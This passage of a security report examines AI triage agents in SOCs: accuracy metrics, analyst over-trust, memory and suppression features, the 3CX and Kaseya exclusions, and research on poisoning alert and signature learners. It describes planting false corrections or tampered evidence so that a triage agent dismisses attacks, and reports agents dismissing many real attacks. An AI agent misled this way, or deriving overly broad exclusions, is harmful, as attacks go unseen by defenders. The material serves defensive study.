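Elastic reports that the AI's accuracy rose from about 60% to 92% after the team added the guides, user details and past cases. Elastic measures accuracy by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. Some of the improvement is probably real, since a guide or a person's job title can help explain an alert.

However, the two figures measure different things. When accuracy was 60%, the analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries because so many were wrong, and they reached their verdicts largely on their own. After the improvements, they began to double-check the summary and close the case straight away. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the score rises as much as if they had confirmed a correct one.

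The past cases can also raise the score, even if the analyst never reads the summary. If analysts usually close tunnel alerts as harmless, an agent that reads their closures can predict the next closure, whether or not the analysts are right. The score is then partly circular, as in a backtest that uses old dispositions.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 92 of 100 cases are harmless, an agent that calls every case harmless scores 92% and misses all eight attacks. Elastic gives no separate figure for attacks. In its example of an AI error, the AI suspected an attack and the analyst chose "False Positive", so the gain may have come mostly from fewer false alarms.

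Elastic added the one-click button after these changes, and every click now counts as agreement. To disagree, an analyst has to open the case and choose another reason, and she may also want to explain the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

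A field study suggests that analysts seldom challenge a benign verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 tickets from a university SOC where an AI companion drafted reports for six analysts. The published counts imply that the analysts agreed with all 38 of its benign verdicts. All 38 alerts may have been harmless, but the researchers caution that the AI had influenced the analysts, who were therefore "not independent evaluators for accuracy".

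The analysts did overrule the companion in the other direction, closing as benign seven alerts that it had called malicious. Banstola and colleagues considered only one of these a clear AI error and the other six judgement calls. Elastic's measure would count all seven as AI errors.

The companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved Cloudflare tunnels, which students at the university often set up. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool for finding it out. A lookup of past closures would have provided that information. But on 26 of the 108 tickets, the analyst deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report, so a later agent reading those reports might think the evidence was stronger than it was.

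### The trial of analysts misled by an AI

Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who had no hint. The figure probably comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025) found in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* that analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when the AI wrongly called them harmless, compared with 17% among analysts who had no AI, a ratio of about 2.7.

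Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) judged emails in random order without AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails that the AI had called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

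Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The AI had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. To create a false benign verdict, he took a malicious email, changed the AI's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. Each queue contained one such email and one harmless email with a false malicious verdict. Bono told the aware group that about 95% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so they knew it could be wrong.

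| Email and AI verdict | What the table counts | Aware group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, AI wrong | Attack missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI right | Correctly judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, AI right | Attack caught | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, AI wrong | Wrongly judged malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Analysts were therefore much more willing to accept a benign verdict, which helped with the many harmless emails but was harmful in the rare cases where the AI had missed an attack.

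Each analyst saw one planted miss, so the headline result compares roughly 26 of 56 analysts with 9 of 52. The order of the emails may explain some of the difference. The aware group saw the planted email after all the emails the AI had flagged, so by then they may have expected only harmless ones. The blind group's results for these emails could separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report them. The trial also paid analysts partly for speed and covered only phishing, so the effect may differ for an alert about a tunnel.

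Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the AI calls harmless, because they will mostly agree with it. The product already closes such emails by itself. Skipping the review may be a sensible use of analysts' time, but their tendency to agree also means that their agreement adds little evidence that a benign verdict was right. An agent that later treats an analyst's closure as the truth is relying largely on the AI's original verdict.

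Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* documentation describes a preview that extends the agent beyond phishing to some identity and cloud alerts. Analysts can correct the agent in plain language, and Microsoft says this feedback refines later decisions.

A SOC could measure its AI's accuracy better by hiding the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded her own. Doing this for a random 5% of cases in a SOC that closes 1,000 a month would give 50 independent comparisons a month. Hiding the old closures too could keep her from repeating the original mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping the judgements separate. It found that people make poor use of AI advice when they see it directly, and that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate.

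### Stellar Cyber's memory test

Stellar Cyber, which sells a security platform with AI triage, tested whether past corrections improve later verdicts. When an analyst overrides the AI and gives a reason, the platform stores the reason and uses it when triaging a matching alert. Stellar Cyber says the reason influences the verdict but isn't a fixed rule, and the analyst still makes the final decision.

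The company took 150 real alerts from a production environment. Several AI reviewers judged each alert without seeing the others' verdicts, and a human expert's labels anchored the results. These reference verdicts are a better standard for the test than the verdicts analysts chose. The company then selected the alerts that its production system had misjudged, stored a correction for each and ran triage again. The share of new verdicts that matched the reference was 13% without the stored corrections and 52% with them.

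The 13% is low because the company chose alerts that the system had already got wrong. It doesn't say how many there were. If there were 23, correct verdicts would have risen from three to twelve. Stellar Cyber cautions that the result comes from a controlled set of corrected alerts and doesn't guarantee the same effect in production.

The system also appears to have processed the same alerts it had stored corrections for, and it still got about half of them wrong. A false correction might therefore also fail about half the time. But the system may follow a correction to "harmless" more often than a correction to "attack", and Stellar Cyber doesn't report how many there were of each.

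Every correction in the test was right, as far as the reference verdicts could establish. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in an agent's stored work spread to similar tasks when the agent retrieves them, so false corrections would probably do some harm. To measure it, Stellar Cyber would need to start with attacks that its system recognises without any memory. A false correction can do little damage to a verdict that is already wrong. The test could then proceed as follows:

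1. Store a false but plausible reason for each attack, such as "PowerShell is patch automation on this host".
2. Run the same attacks again and count how many the system now dismisses.
3. Change the user, the machine or the command to find out how far the false reason reaches.
4. Add clear evidence of an attack, such as a connection to a known malicious server, and see whether the system overrides the stored reason.
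5. Let analysts close the resulting cases, store their closures and repeat the test for several rounds.

If the system caught 90 of 100 attacks without memory and 55 after the false corrections, the memory would have made it miss 35 more attacks. The company could weigh that loss against the improvement from accurate corrections.

The PowerShell reason in the first step is Stellar Cyber's example of good feedback, which it values far more than a click on "False Positive". The same detail could make a false explanation more harmful. If an intruder persuades an analyst to write that PowerShell is patch automation, the system has a reason to dismiss the intruder's next command. Stellar Cyber lets users see what influenced a verdict and overrule it, so an investigator may be able to trace the mistake to the analyst's explanation.

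### Red Canary's written instructions

Red Canary's customers write their exceptions in advance as instructions, so an investigator can read them. When Red Canary finds a possible threat, its Threat Review Agent compares the threat with the customer's instructions and decides whether to suppress it. The agent applies the instructions only to threats classified as "Suspicious Activity", which limits what a bad instruction can hide. Red Canary may also override an instruction.

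AI also checks the instructions. According to Red Canary's *Customizations*, automated workflows accept or reject each instruction or suggest changes. They can detect an instruction that is too vague, but they may be unable to check whether the customer's explanation is true.

Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* gives an example that suppresses any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", because the customer uses that program only for testing. An intruder could exploit this by giving his own program the same name, as with LimaCharlie's suppression by file name. Another example covers sign-ins from unusual places. It is safer because it also requires a registered device and a successful check against the company's access policy, and an intruder with only a stolen password would not meet those conditions.

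A newer Red Canary feature analyses a customer's earlier context and notes to suggest further instructions. If an employee noted that a developer's tunnels were harmless tests, the software might suggest suppressing them all. The customer can judge that suggestion once, as a standing instruction. By contrast, Elastic's agents infer a new pattern for each alert. Analysts can read the pattern in the case comment, but there is no single text to correct.

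Customers can also find the threats that the agent has suppressed. Red Canary's *Manage Suppressed Threats* describes a filter that lists them, each with an explanation and a link to the instruction that the agent applied. A reviewer who learns that an intruder has used the name BlackBear can look for other threats suppressed for the same reason.

A customer can reopen a threat that the agent wrongly suppressed, but this doesn't fully undo the suppression. Red Canary's *Timeline Shows Threat Suppressed by Threat Review Agent* warns that reopening a threat doesn't start the automated responses that a newly published one would trigger. If the company relies on those responses to isolate infected laptops, someone has to do it by hand. The reopened threat also stays out of the customer's reports and statistics. Straka reports that early customers had up to 80% fewer false positives in identity-related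 detections, but gives no figure for attacks that the agent suppressed. A customer who wants that figure has to keep her own count of the threats she reopens.

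## The 3CX intrusion: real alerts dismissed as false positives

3CX sells software for business phone calls over the internet and claims more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. In March 2023 it distributed an update to its desktop application that contained malware. Security products correctly flagged the application, but for about a week many of the people who read the alerts, at 3CX and among its customers, took them for false positives. Some customers then added exclusions.

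The intruders had entered 3CX's network the year before. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the incident response company that 3CX hired. An employee had installed an already infected trading program on a personal computer. The intruders stole the employee's 3CX password, logged in to the company network and eventually took over the computers on which 3CX builds its Windows and Mac applications. 3CX then signed and distributed the infected versions itself. Mandiant attributes the attack to a group with North Korean links.

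### From the first alerts to confirmation

The infected Windows applications that Huntress (2023) found on its customers' computers carried a 3CX signature dated 13 March. Palo Alto Networks' *3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's XDR product stopped the 3CX application from running shellcode (machine code loaded straight into memory) at 127 customers between 9 and 30 March. The earliest blocks came before the signature date, so they probably involved a different version of the application.

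On 22 March, detections of the application rose sharply in SentinelOne, another endpoint security product. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, customers complained on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne had flagged and removed the application. The forum's moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that his team had tested the application on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with scores of antivirus engines. He said the scan found nothing, so "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive" (Vumetric, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). The team repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result.

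On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity from the signed application, including, in a few cases, an intruder typing commands by hand. Huntress received its first question about the report at 11:40 a.m. US Eastern time, and SentinelOne published an analysis that evening. On 30 March, eight days after the first complaints on the forum, 3CX confirmed that several Windows and Mac versions had a security issue, and Galea told customers to uninstall the application.

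3CX later said that a third party reported the attack on 29 March. Galea's account shows that the company knew about the SentinelOne alerts before then, so the date presumably marks the first report 3CX accepted as evidence of an attack. BTW Media points out that the private emails and support tickets from that week aren't public. The public evidence supports criticism of how 3CX handled the alerts, but it doesn't prove that anyone there knowingly ignored an attack.

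### Which exclusions are documented

The clearest evidence comes from Fortinet, which makes the endpoint product FortiEDR. It reports that "many organizations" took the alerts that began on 22 March for false positives and set exceptions, some poorly scoped, in their security products. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses software for tampering, also reports that many organisations and managed security providers whitelisted the application. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes customers who overrode the block because they needed their phones.

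None of the three gives a number or names a company. That week, Barracuda's *Cybersecurity Threat Advisory* (2023) told customers to remove any exclusion for 3CX, and Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* (2023) advised against creating one. Both companies evidently considered such exclusions likely, but their warnings don't show how many customers had them.

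It is unclear whether 3CX itself recommended exclusions. ReversingLabs claims that 3CX advised users to whitelist the application, but TechTarget describes only moderators who sent customers to SentinelOne. TechTarget's weaker claim fits the other evidence better.

Many organisations reportedly set exclusions, so it is plausible that an exclusion let the attack succeed at a particular company, but this is an inference. Most of these organisations may have escaped serious harm anyway. 3CX believed that the attackers chose which computers would receive the later stages, and that the malware stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems. According to BTW Media, the security company Kaspersky found one of the later backdoors on fewer than ten of the machines it could observe.

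### Why the false-positive verdict seemed sound

The application came from a known supplier through its normal update channel, and it had a valid digital signature. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The attackers controlled the build computers, so the malware was already in the application when 3CX signed it. One of the two altered libraries (files of shared code that a program loads) kept a valid signature from Microsoft, although the attackers had added an encrypted payload to it.

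Internet telephone applications also trigger alerts that really are false positives. Galea said that such alerts were not unusual, and Fortinet's tests support him. When Fortinet installed the infected version, FortiEDR raised an alert because the application had opened a network port. The clean version also opens a port, so that alert was a false positive for both versions.

The VirusTotal result was weaker evidence than it looked, because a file scan can miss malware that no engine recognises yet, whereas SentinelOne had reacted to the program's behaviour when it ran. Running the scan again had the same limitation. A short trial on a spare computer might also have been falsely reassuring, because the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers.

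The number of reports couldn't show whether the alerts were false positives. A faulty detection can trigger the same alert about a harmless program for many customers within hours, and an infected update produces the same surge of alerts. Comparing vendors would have been more useful. According to TechTarget, products from Sophos and ESET had also flagged the application, which a mistake by SentinelOne wouldn't explain. An investigator could also have checked whether the alerts on each computer began with a new version of SentinelOne or of 3CX.

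Leaving the application blocked caused immediate disruption. One customer told Palo Alto Networks, "You demolished my call center." Palo Alto Networks' researchers needed almost a day to work out what their product had detected. Huntress sent 2,783 reports about infected applications but decided against isolating the computers automatically, because that might have cut off its customers' phones.

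3CX later admitted that its alert handling "needed significant improvement" and published new guidelines. In a forum thread after that, *3CX's False positive EDR System Alert*, its staff still marked an ESET alert as a false positive because they had received no further information and no similar reports. Tuning software would treat a closure like that as evidence that the activity was harmless, although it shows only that the investigation stopped.

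### Correlated errors among analysts

Suppose five analysts each wrongly dismiss one attack in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will dismiss the same attack only once in 100,000. But if all five decide by checking the signature, an attack with a valid signature will fool all of them. Their agreement then shows only that the signature is valid, which one analyst could have established alone.

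Suppose one in 100 alerts of this kind comes from infected software. Harmless and infected versions both pass the signature check, so the chance of infection is still one in 100 after 50 analysts have performed the check. Now suppose one analyst runs the application on an isolated computer for eight days and records every address it contacts. If this test detects the malware nine times in ten and she finds nothing, the chance of infection falls to about one in 1,000.

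Software that counts dispositions would still treat the 50 closures as much stronger evidence than hers. Requiring a minimum number of closures protects against one analyst's slip, but it gives little protection here because a popular application can produce 50 alerts in a morning. Requiring verdicts from several companies wouldn't help much either if their analysts had all read the same forum thread. The tuning software would need a record of what each analyst checked, which the disposition alone doesn't provide.

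### A thought experiment with derived rules

The following company is imaginary, though the malware behaves as researchers described it. On 22 March, the company's endpoint product raises shellcode alerts about the 3CX application on 40 laptops. Analysts check the signature, read the forum and close all 40 cases as false positives. The cases share only the program and its signer, so tuning software proposes this condition:

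```
not process.code_signature.subject_name == "3CX Ltd"
```

If an engineer adds the condition only to the shellcode rule, much as Sentinel's recommended exclusions apply to one rule at a time, other rules can still catch the attack. FortiEDR, for example, raised a separate "Unmapped Executable" alert when the final payload loaded into memory and tried to contact the attackers. This alert came about a week after installation and would have given the company's analysts a second chance to catch the attack.

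If the condition applies to every rule, the second alert disappears too, because the payload ran inside the 3CX process and its actions carried 3CX's name and signature. If the company turned one of the searches that Elastic Security Labs published for the attack into a detection rule, the exclusion would defeat that rule as well. The search looks for programs signed by 3CX that load untrusted libraries from their own folder, and the exclusion removes every program signed by 3CX.

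A triage agent that uses old closures as precedent would leave all the rules in place. The outcome would then depend on which earlier cases it considered similar:

| Later event on a laptop | Exclusion in the shellcode rule | Exclusion in every rule | Closures used as precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The application runs the same shellcode again | No alert | No alert | Alert, probably dismissed |
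| The final payload loads inside the application | Alert | No alert | Alert, dismissed if the agent matches cases by application |
| The application contacts a known malicious address | Alert | Alert only if the rule ignores which program made the connection | Alert, with new evidence against the precedent |
| The intruder starts a separate program | Alert | Alert, unless 3CX's signature covers the program | Alert, with little precedent |

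The table assumes the company has a working rule for each event. Elastic's triage agents look up past cases from the same detection rule, so the 40 shellcode closures wouldn't appear when a different rule reported the final payload. An agent that searched by program name would find all 40.

Exclusions in endpoint products can also do more damage than exclusions in a SIEM, because an endpoint product can block attacks as well as report them. If the exclusion covers blocking too, the malware runs. A false precedent would leave the block in place, and the analyst would only misunderstand the reason for it.

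A suppression rule based on the application's folder would hide different things from one based on its signature. The attackers had put their malicious code in two libraries in that folder, and 3CX's signature didn't cover both of them. Once antivirus companies had learned to recognise the libraries, a file scanner that exempted only files signed by 3CX might still detect them, but one that skipped the whole folder would miss them.

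After 29 March, the company could look for the attack without relying on its alerts. CrowdStrike published 21 domains that the malware used, and an investigator could search stored network records for them. She would also have to correct the 40 dispositions, because an agent with a 30-day lookup would otherwise keep finding them until 21 April, three weeks after 3CX had confirmed the attack.

The exclusion would have to be removed separately. 3CX planned to sign its repaired application with a new certificate, so an exclusion tied to the old certificate would not match the new version. But an exclusion tied to the company's name or the folder would still match it, along with any later infected update.

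### Kaseya's excluded folders

Huntress compared the possible scale of the 3CX attack with that of an attack on Kaseya's customers on 2 July 2021. Kaseya makes VSA, a program that IT service firms use to manage their clients' computers. Criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers to send the REvil ransomware to those computers, disguised as an update. They used a folder that many customers had already excluded.

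The security company Sophos reported at the time that Kaseya required customers to exclude VSA's application folders and its "working" folder, normally `C:\kworking`, from antivirus scanning. VSA's software on each computer wrote the ransomware to the working folder as `agent.crt`, and a command then decoded it into a program, `agent.exe`, in the same folder.

Kaseya had a practical reason for the exclusions, because antivirus products may mistake a remote management program for an attack when it installs software and runs scripts. But the exclusions applied to a folder, so they covered anything VSA put there. The criminals didn't have to deceive an analyst or wait for someone to close a case. They may not even have chosen the folder for its exclusion, because VSA used it for ordinary work.

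The command that decoded the ransomware also tried to turn off protections in Microsoft Defender. The attack might therefore have succeeded on some computers without any exclusion, so it isn't possible to say how many infections the excluded folder caused.

### No confirmed case involving an AI agent

People, not AI agents, chose the exclusions in both cases. In 2023, people at customers and service providers decided that the 3CX alerts were false and set exclusions. In 2021, customers followed Kaseya's instructions to set them. The two attacks are evidence that wrong verdicts can lead to exclusions and that attackers can benefit from a standing exclusion, but they don't show that software would have proposed the same exclusions.

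As of early December 2026, no publicly reported intrusion appears to have involved an exclusion or suppression that an AI agent derived from wrongly closed cases. Some of the relevant products are very new, including LimaCharlie's suppression-writing agent and Panther's automatic tuning, which both date from March 2026. An incident could also be hard to recognise, because an investigator would have to find the rule that hid the attack, establish that an agent had proposed it, and trace it to the closed cases.

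## Research on learned alarm filters and planted evidence

Most of the evidence about derived rules comes from experiments because there is no confirmed intrusion to study. The earliest experiments date from the 2000s. Intrusion detection systems, which watch networks and computers for signs of an attack, already raised more alarms than analysts could read, and researchers tried to learn from old alarms which new ones a team could safely ignore. Others soon showed that an attacker who controls part of the data can mislead software that writes security rules from it.

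### Clustering old alarms to find their causes

Julisch and Dacier (2002) mined past alarms to learn how to handle later ones more efficiently. They first tried rules about alarms that tend to occur together, but ran into difficulties. They then developed a clustering method and tested it extensively on real-world data, where knowledge from old alarms made new ones easier to handle.

Dacier and Julisch describe the basic step in a patent application from the same year, *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*. The program picks one attribute of the alarms, such as the source address, and replaces its value in every alarm with a more general one. It repeats this so that alarms that were different become identical. An investigator then looks for the root cause of the generalised alarm.

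Suppose 5,000 alarms about malformed packets come from 40 machines in one branch office. The program replaces each address with the office's network and merges the alarms into a single line, "malformed packets from the branch office". An engineer finds a faulty router there. She can repair it, which stops the alarms without hiding anything, or write a filter for alarms that fit the description. The filter would cover every machine in the office, including those that never raised the alarm.

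The program can form the cluster without dispositions, so nobody has to close 5,000 cases first. But the engineer's single judgement then applies to all 5,000 alarms, and an attack among them would go unnoticed unless she happened to look at it.

### ALAC and its readable rules

*Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2004) introduced the Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification (ALAC), a system that learns from analysts' verdicts. Pietraszek's dissertation, *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (2006), gives a fuller account.

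An analyst labels alerts as true or false, and a program called RIPPER searches for short combinations of conditions that separate the two groups. ALAC uses these rules to classify new alerts. When its accuracy drops below a set level, it learns new rules from all the labels collected so far. Pietraszek wanted analysts to be able to check the rules, so he ruled out methods whose results people can't read. He also gave attack alerts 50 times the weight of false ones in training.

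In "recommender mode" the analyst reviews every alert along with ALAC's suggestion. In "agent mode" ALAC discards alerts that it confidently considers false.

One of the learned rules classifies an alert as false if the same detection has fired recently, another alert has just named the same target, and ALAC has classified nothing as an intrusion in the last minute. The rule therefore relies partly on ALAC's own earlier verdicts. Pietraszek warned that with such rules, one misclassified attack alert can cause the system to miss every alert linked to it. Elastic's triage agents could make a similar chain of errors because they look up past closures.

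Another rule dismissed every alert from an internal machine whose operating system was categorized as "other". It came from a variant of ALAC that learned to describe false alerts instead of attacks, and Pietraszek found that this variant tended to produce overly general rules. An exclusion also describes harmless activity, so tuning software may tend to write overly general exclusions.

Pietraszek tested ALAC on alerts from a simulated military network, which the US defence research agency DARPA had created in 1999, and on alerts from a real corporate network. The results below are for agent mode:

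| | Simulated network | Corporate network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 5 weeks | 1 month |
| Alerts | 59,812 | 47,099 |
| Alerts labelled as attacks | 11,709 | 13,383 |
| False alerts that ALAC discarded | 60% | 38% |
| Attack alerts classified as false | 2.6% | 0.65% |
| False alerts classified as attacks | 2.5% | 13% |

The analyst would still have seen about half of the misclassified attack alerts. These percentages count alerts, and a single network scan could trigger thousands of them, so they don't show how many separate attacks ALAC would have hidden.

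Both data sets also contained unusually many attack alerts. Pietraszek later collected alerts from 20 customers of IBM's managed security service, where analysts had linked only 12 of the average customer's 3,896 daily alerts to an incident. An analyst there would have had far fewer examples of attacks to train ALAC.

### The sample that ALAC keeps showing

ALAC discards an alert only if it classifies the alert as false with at least 90% confidence and doesn't select it for a random sample. At a sampling rate of 25%, one in four of the alerts it would otherwise discard goes to the analyst, who confirms or corrects the label. ALAC learns from these reviewed labels, but it can't learn from the alerts it discards because nobody has checked them.

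Pietraszek gave two reasons for the sample. Without it, ALAC might begin to classify every alert as false with high confidence and discard them all, so the analyst would never see the alerts that could correct the mistake. Discarding only false alerts would also leave too high a proportion of attacks in the training data, and the learner needs a realistic mixture.

He tried three sampling rates. Rates below 10% led to too many errors, while rates far above 50% left the analyst with nearly as much work as before. The results in the table are for 25%.

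An exclusion in Sentinel has, in effect, a sampling rate of zero. A team could instead let through a random quarter of the matching events. A scanner that runs weekly would then trigger roughly one alert a month, and an analyst could check whether someone had actually scheduled the scan.

Sampling works only if the analyst judges the sample correctly. In Pietraszek's experiments, the labels came from DARPA's list of staged attacks or from his own review of the corporate alerts, and the system treated them as correct. The experiments show that sampling can correct the software's mistakes, but they didn't test what happens when an intruder has deceived the analyst. The analyst also has to verify a label that ALAC has already chosen. As in Bono's phishing trial, that could make her more likely to miss an attack that the software has wrongly labeled harmless.

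Pietraszek considered mistakes by analysts. Suppose one intrusion triggers three alerts, and the analyst overlooks the first but recognises the other two. She has still found the intrusion, so her mistake matters little for the response, but it matters more for the learner because two nearly identical alerts now have opposite labels.

Clustering can help find such contradictions. Pietraszek extended CLARAty, a system that groups alerts much as Julisch and Dacier did, and showed that it could help investigate missed intrusions and correct analysts' original labels. Processing the clusters automatically reduced the number of alerts by 63% on average. But clustering is less likely to expose a deception that worked every time, because all the alerts in the cluster would carry the same wrong label.

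### Misleading software that writes worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers. Around 2006, researchers were building systems to stop worms faster than people could. These systems collected suspicious network traffic, compared it with ordinary traffic and wrote a signature, a pattern that firewalls could block. One of them, Polygraph, looked for short strings of bytes that all the suspicious samples shared, because a worm can disguise most of its content but usually needs certain bytes to exploit a flaw.

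Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker could defeat Polygraph's signature learning even if every sample was labelled correctly. The attacker controlled only the content of his own worm. He added strings that the worm didn't need, and Polygraph included them in the signature because they appeared in all the samples. Later copies that left out one of those strings no longer matched the signature.

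The researchers modelled a worm outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with 1,000 monitored addresses collecting samples. Against an ordinary disguised worm, Polygraph needed five samples, and about 5,000 computers became infected before it had a working signature. When the worm contained 400 unnecessary strings, Polygraph needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 330,000 computers. The model favoured the defenders because it assumed that every new signature reached all the firewalls instantly.

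In a second version of the attack, each copy of the worm contained a random selection of the strings. After 100 samples, all the copies still had about 242 of the 400 strings in common, so the signature required all of those. It missed about 70% of new copies because they lacked at least one of the required strings. Hamsa, a competing system, missed only about 5% under the same attack because it stopped adding strings once a signature was specific enough.

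Newsome and colleagues also attacked a version of Polygraph that scored each string by how much more often it appeared in suspicious traffic than in ordinary traffic. Their worm included features of legitimate traffic. Collecting more samples didn't help, and the operator had to choose between blocking some legitimate users and missing every copy of the worm. An attacker could make this attack easier by planting traffic in the collection of ordinary samples before finding a flaw to exploit. That collection corresponds to the cases a SOC has closed as harmless.

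In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues also let the attacker control extra traffic. Each copy of the worm arrived with a fake attack that couldn't infect anything. The system classified both as suspicious, usually because they came from the same source or reached the same decoy computer.

Polygraph's developers had reported that it could tolerate 80% noise in its samples. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% was enough to make its signatures unreliable if an attacker designed the noise. In one test they used ten copies of the worm and ten fakes, and no setting of the scoring version gave both few false alarms and few misses. Polygraph wasn't publicly available, so they tested their own reconstruction of it. Whatever the exact percentage, a system that copes with random errors may fail with far fewer errors if an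 attacker chooses them.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how an attacker can use automatic signature generation to block legitimate users. The attacker sends suspicious traffic containing content that those users also send. The system writes a signature for that content, and the firewall blocks all traffic that matches it. The amount of traffic the attacker must plant depends on how many suspicious samples the system requires before it writes a signature.

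In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) argued that checking each new signature against a collection of normal traffic fails as a defence if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They described two attacks that the check can't stop. Past traffic can't contain a web page that a company will publish next month, for example, so the check wouldn't reject a signature that blocks the page. Backtesting an exclusion has a similar weakness, since it can only count attacks that someone has already recorded.

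### What carries over to exclusions

A worm signature describes attacks and an exclusion describes harmless activity, so the same learning error can have opposite effects. Unnecessary strings made Polygraph's signatures too narrow, so worms got through. An exclusion with too many conditions would hide too few alerts, and the SOC would keep getting unwanted ones. An exclusion is dangerous when it is too broad, and in this respect the allergy attack is the closest parallel, because it made the learner write a condition that also covered legitimate traffic.

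The finding about correct labels also applies to the svc-backup exclusion, which was too broad even though every closure behind it was right. Newsome and colleagues recommended analysing what each part of a sample does instead of comparing samples as "bags of bits". Similarly, tuning software could use the reason recorded in the closure to limit the exclusion to the backup server's new address.

Polygraph collected its samples automatically, whereas a closure has to get past a person or an agent who can ask questions and look up other records. A false closure is therefore harder to obtain than a fake network connection, but one or two may be enough for Sentinel or the detection-as-code runbook.

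Mistakes in worm signatures also tend to be corrected sooner than mistakes in exclusions. In the model by Newsome and colleagues, a copy of the worm that got past the signature could still reach a monitored address and become a new sample, and after 400 samples the system had a signature that worked. An exclusion produces no new alerts that could be used to correct it.

### One altered item of evidence

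If an AI agent closes the cases, its judgement is the first barrier against planted evidence. Wilson, of Microsoft, tested that judgement in *The Weight of Evidence*, a study she presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. She built a representative triage agent, divided evidence tampering into four types and changed exactly one item of evidence in each trial.

Altering one field that an attacker controls could change the agent's verdict. The agent's reasoning remained coherent, so "the failure reads exactly like good work." Wilson recommends that SOCs monitor for silent closures first, because an alert that the agent wrongly escalates at least reaches a person.

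Changing one item at a time makes it easier to identify what caused a different verdict. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a researcher also has to run the unaltered case several times for comparison. Wilson's abstract doesn't report how often the verdict changed, so it is evidence that such a deception can work, but not of how likely one is to succeed.

The coherent reasoning is a particular problem for derived rules because the runbook's tuning agent looks for explanations in case comments, where a deceived triage agent could leave a convincing one. An engineer who read only the comment would have little reason to object. She might find the contradiction if she checked a record the attacker couldn't edit, such as the company's schedule of approved changes, since the rest of the evidence in Wilson's trials was still genuine.

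### Attacks that agents dismiss without any tampering

Triage agents also dismiss many real attacks when nobody has tampered with the evidence. In the October 2026 benchmark *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the five existing approaches dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts.

The benchmark replays recorded logs from a test network through a working SIEM. The agent gets one alert, searches the logs and decides whether to dismiss or escalate the alert. Nearly all the attack alerts came from early stages, with 126 from attempts to guess the names of hidden web pages and 94 from scans for flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the agents recognise later stages, such as data theft.

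All five approaches used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents may well do better. The design around the model also made a large difference. AIDA, the study's redesigned agent, used GPT-4.1 too but dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. One of its components proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides.

AIDA also can't dismiss an alert until it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or its investigation is sufficiently complete. The other five approaches had no such requirement. ReAct, a common design in which the agent chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches found records and 30.3% when at least one did.

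The study didn't derive any rules from the closures, but its data give an estimate of the false-positive rates that tuning software would have calculated. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. The best of the five approaches missed 91 attacks, so it must have dismissed at least 86 of those 220 alerts. Software that used its verdicts would calculate a false-positive rate of at least 39% for the two rules combined, although the true rate was zero. With the worst approach, the apparent rate would be about 70%, the level at which the runbook's weekly job starts searching for ways to tune a rule.

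Asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't solve this. When the agent reviewed its first verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct verdicts to wrong ones. When it instead wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 mistakes but changed 132 correct verdicts to wrong ones.

Comparing different approaches would be more useful. At least one of the five escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas the best single approach escalated 134. A SOC could use a closure as evidence for a rule only if all five approaches agreed that the alert was harmless. Under that policy, 26 attack alerts would still count as harmless, and the SOC would exclude 143 harmless alerts. That is a small loss for tuning, which can wait for more evidence, but running five investigations per alert costs more than running one.

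### An experiment that would test the whole chain

None of these experiments follows a false closure through a derived rule to a missed attack. Each covers part of the way:

| Experiment | False or planted material | What the software learned | Later attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
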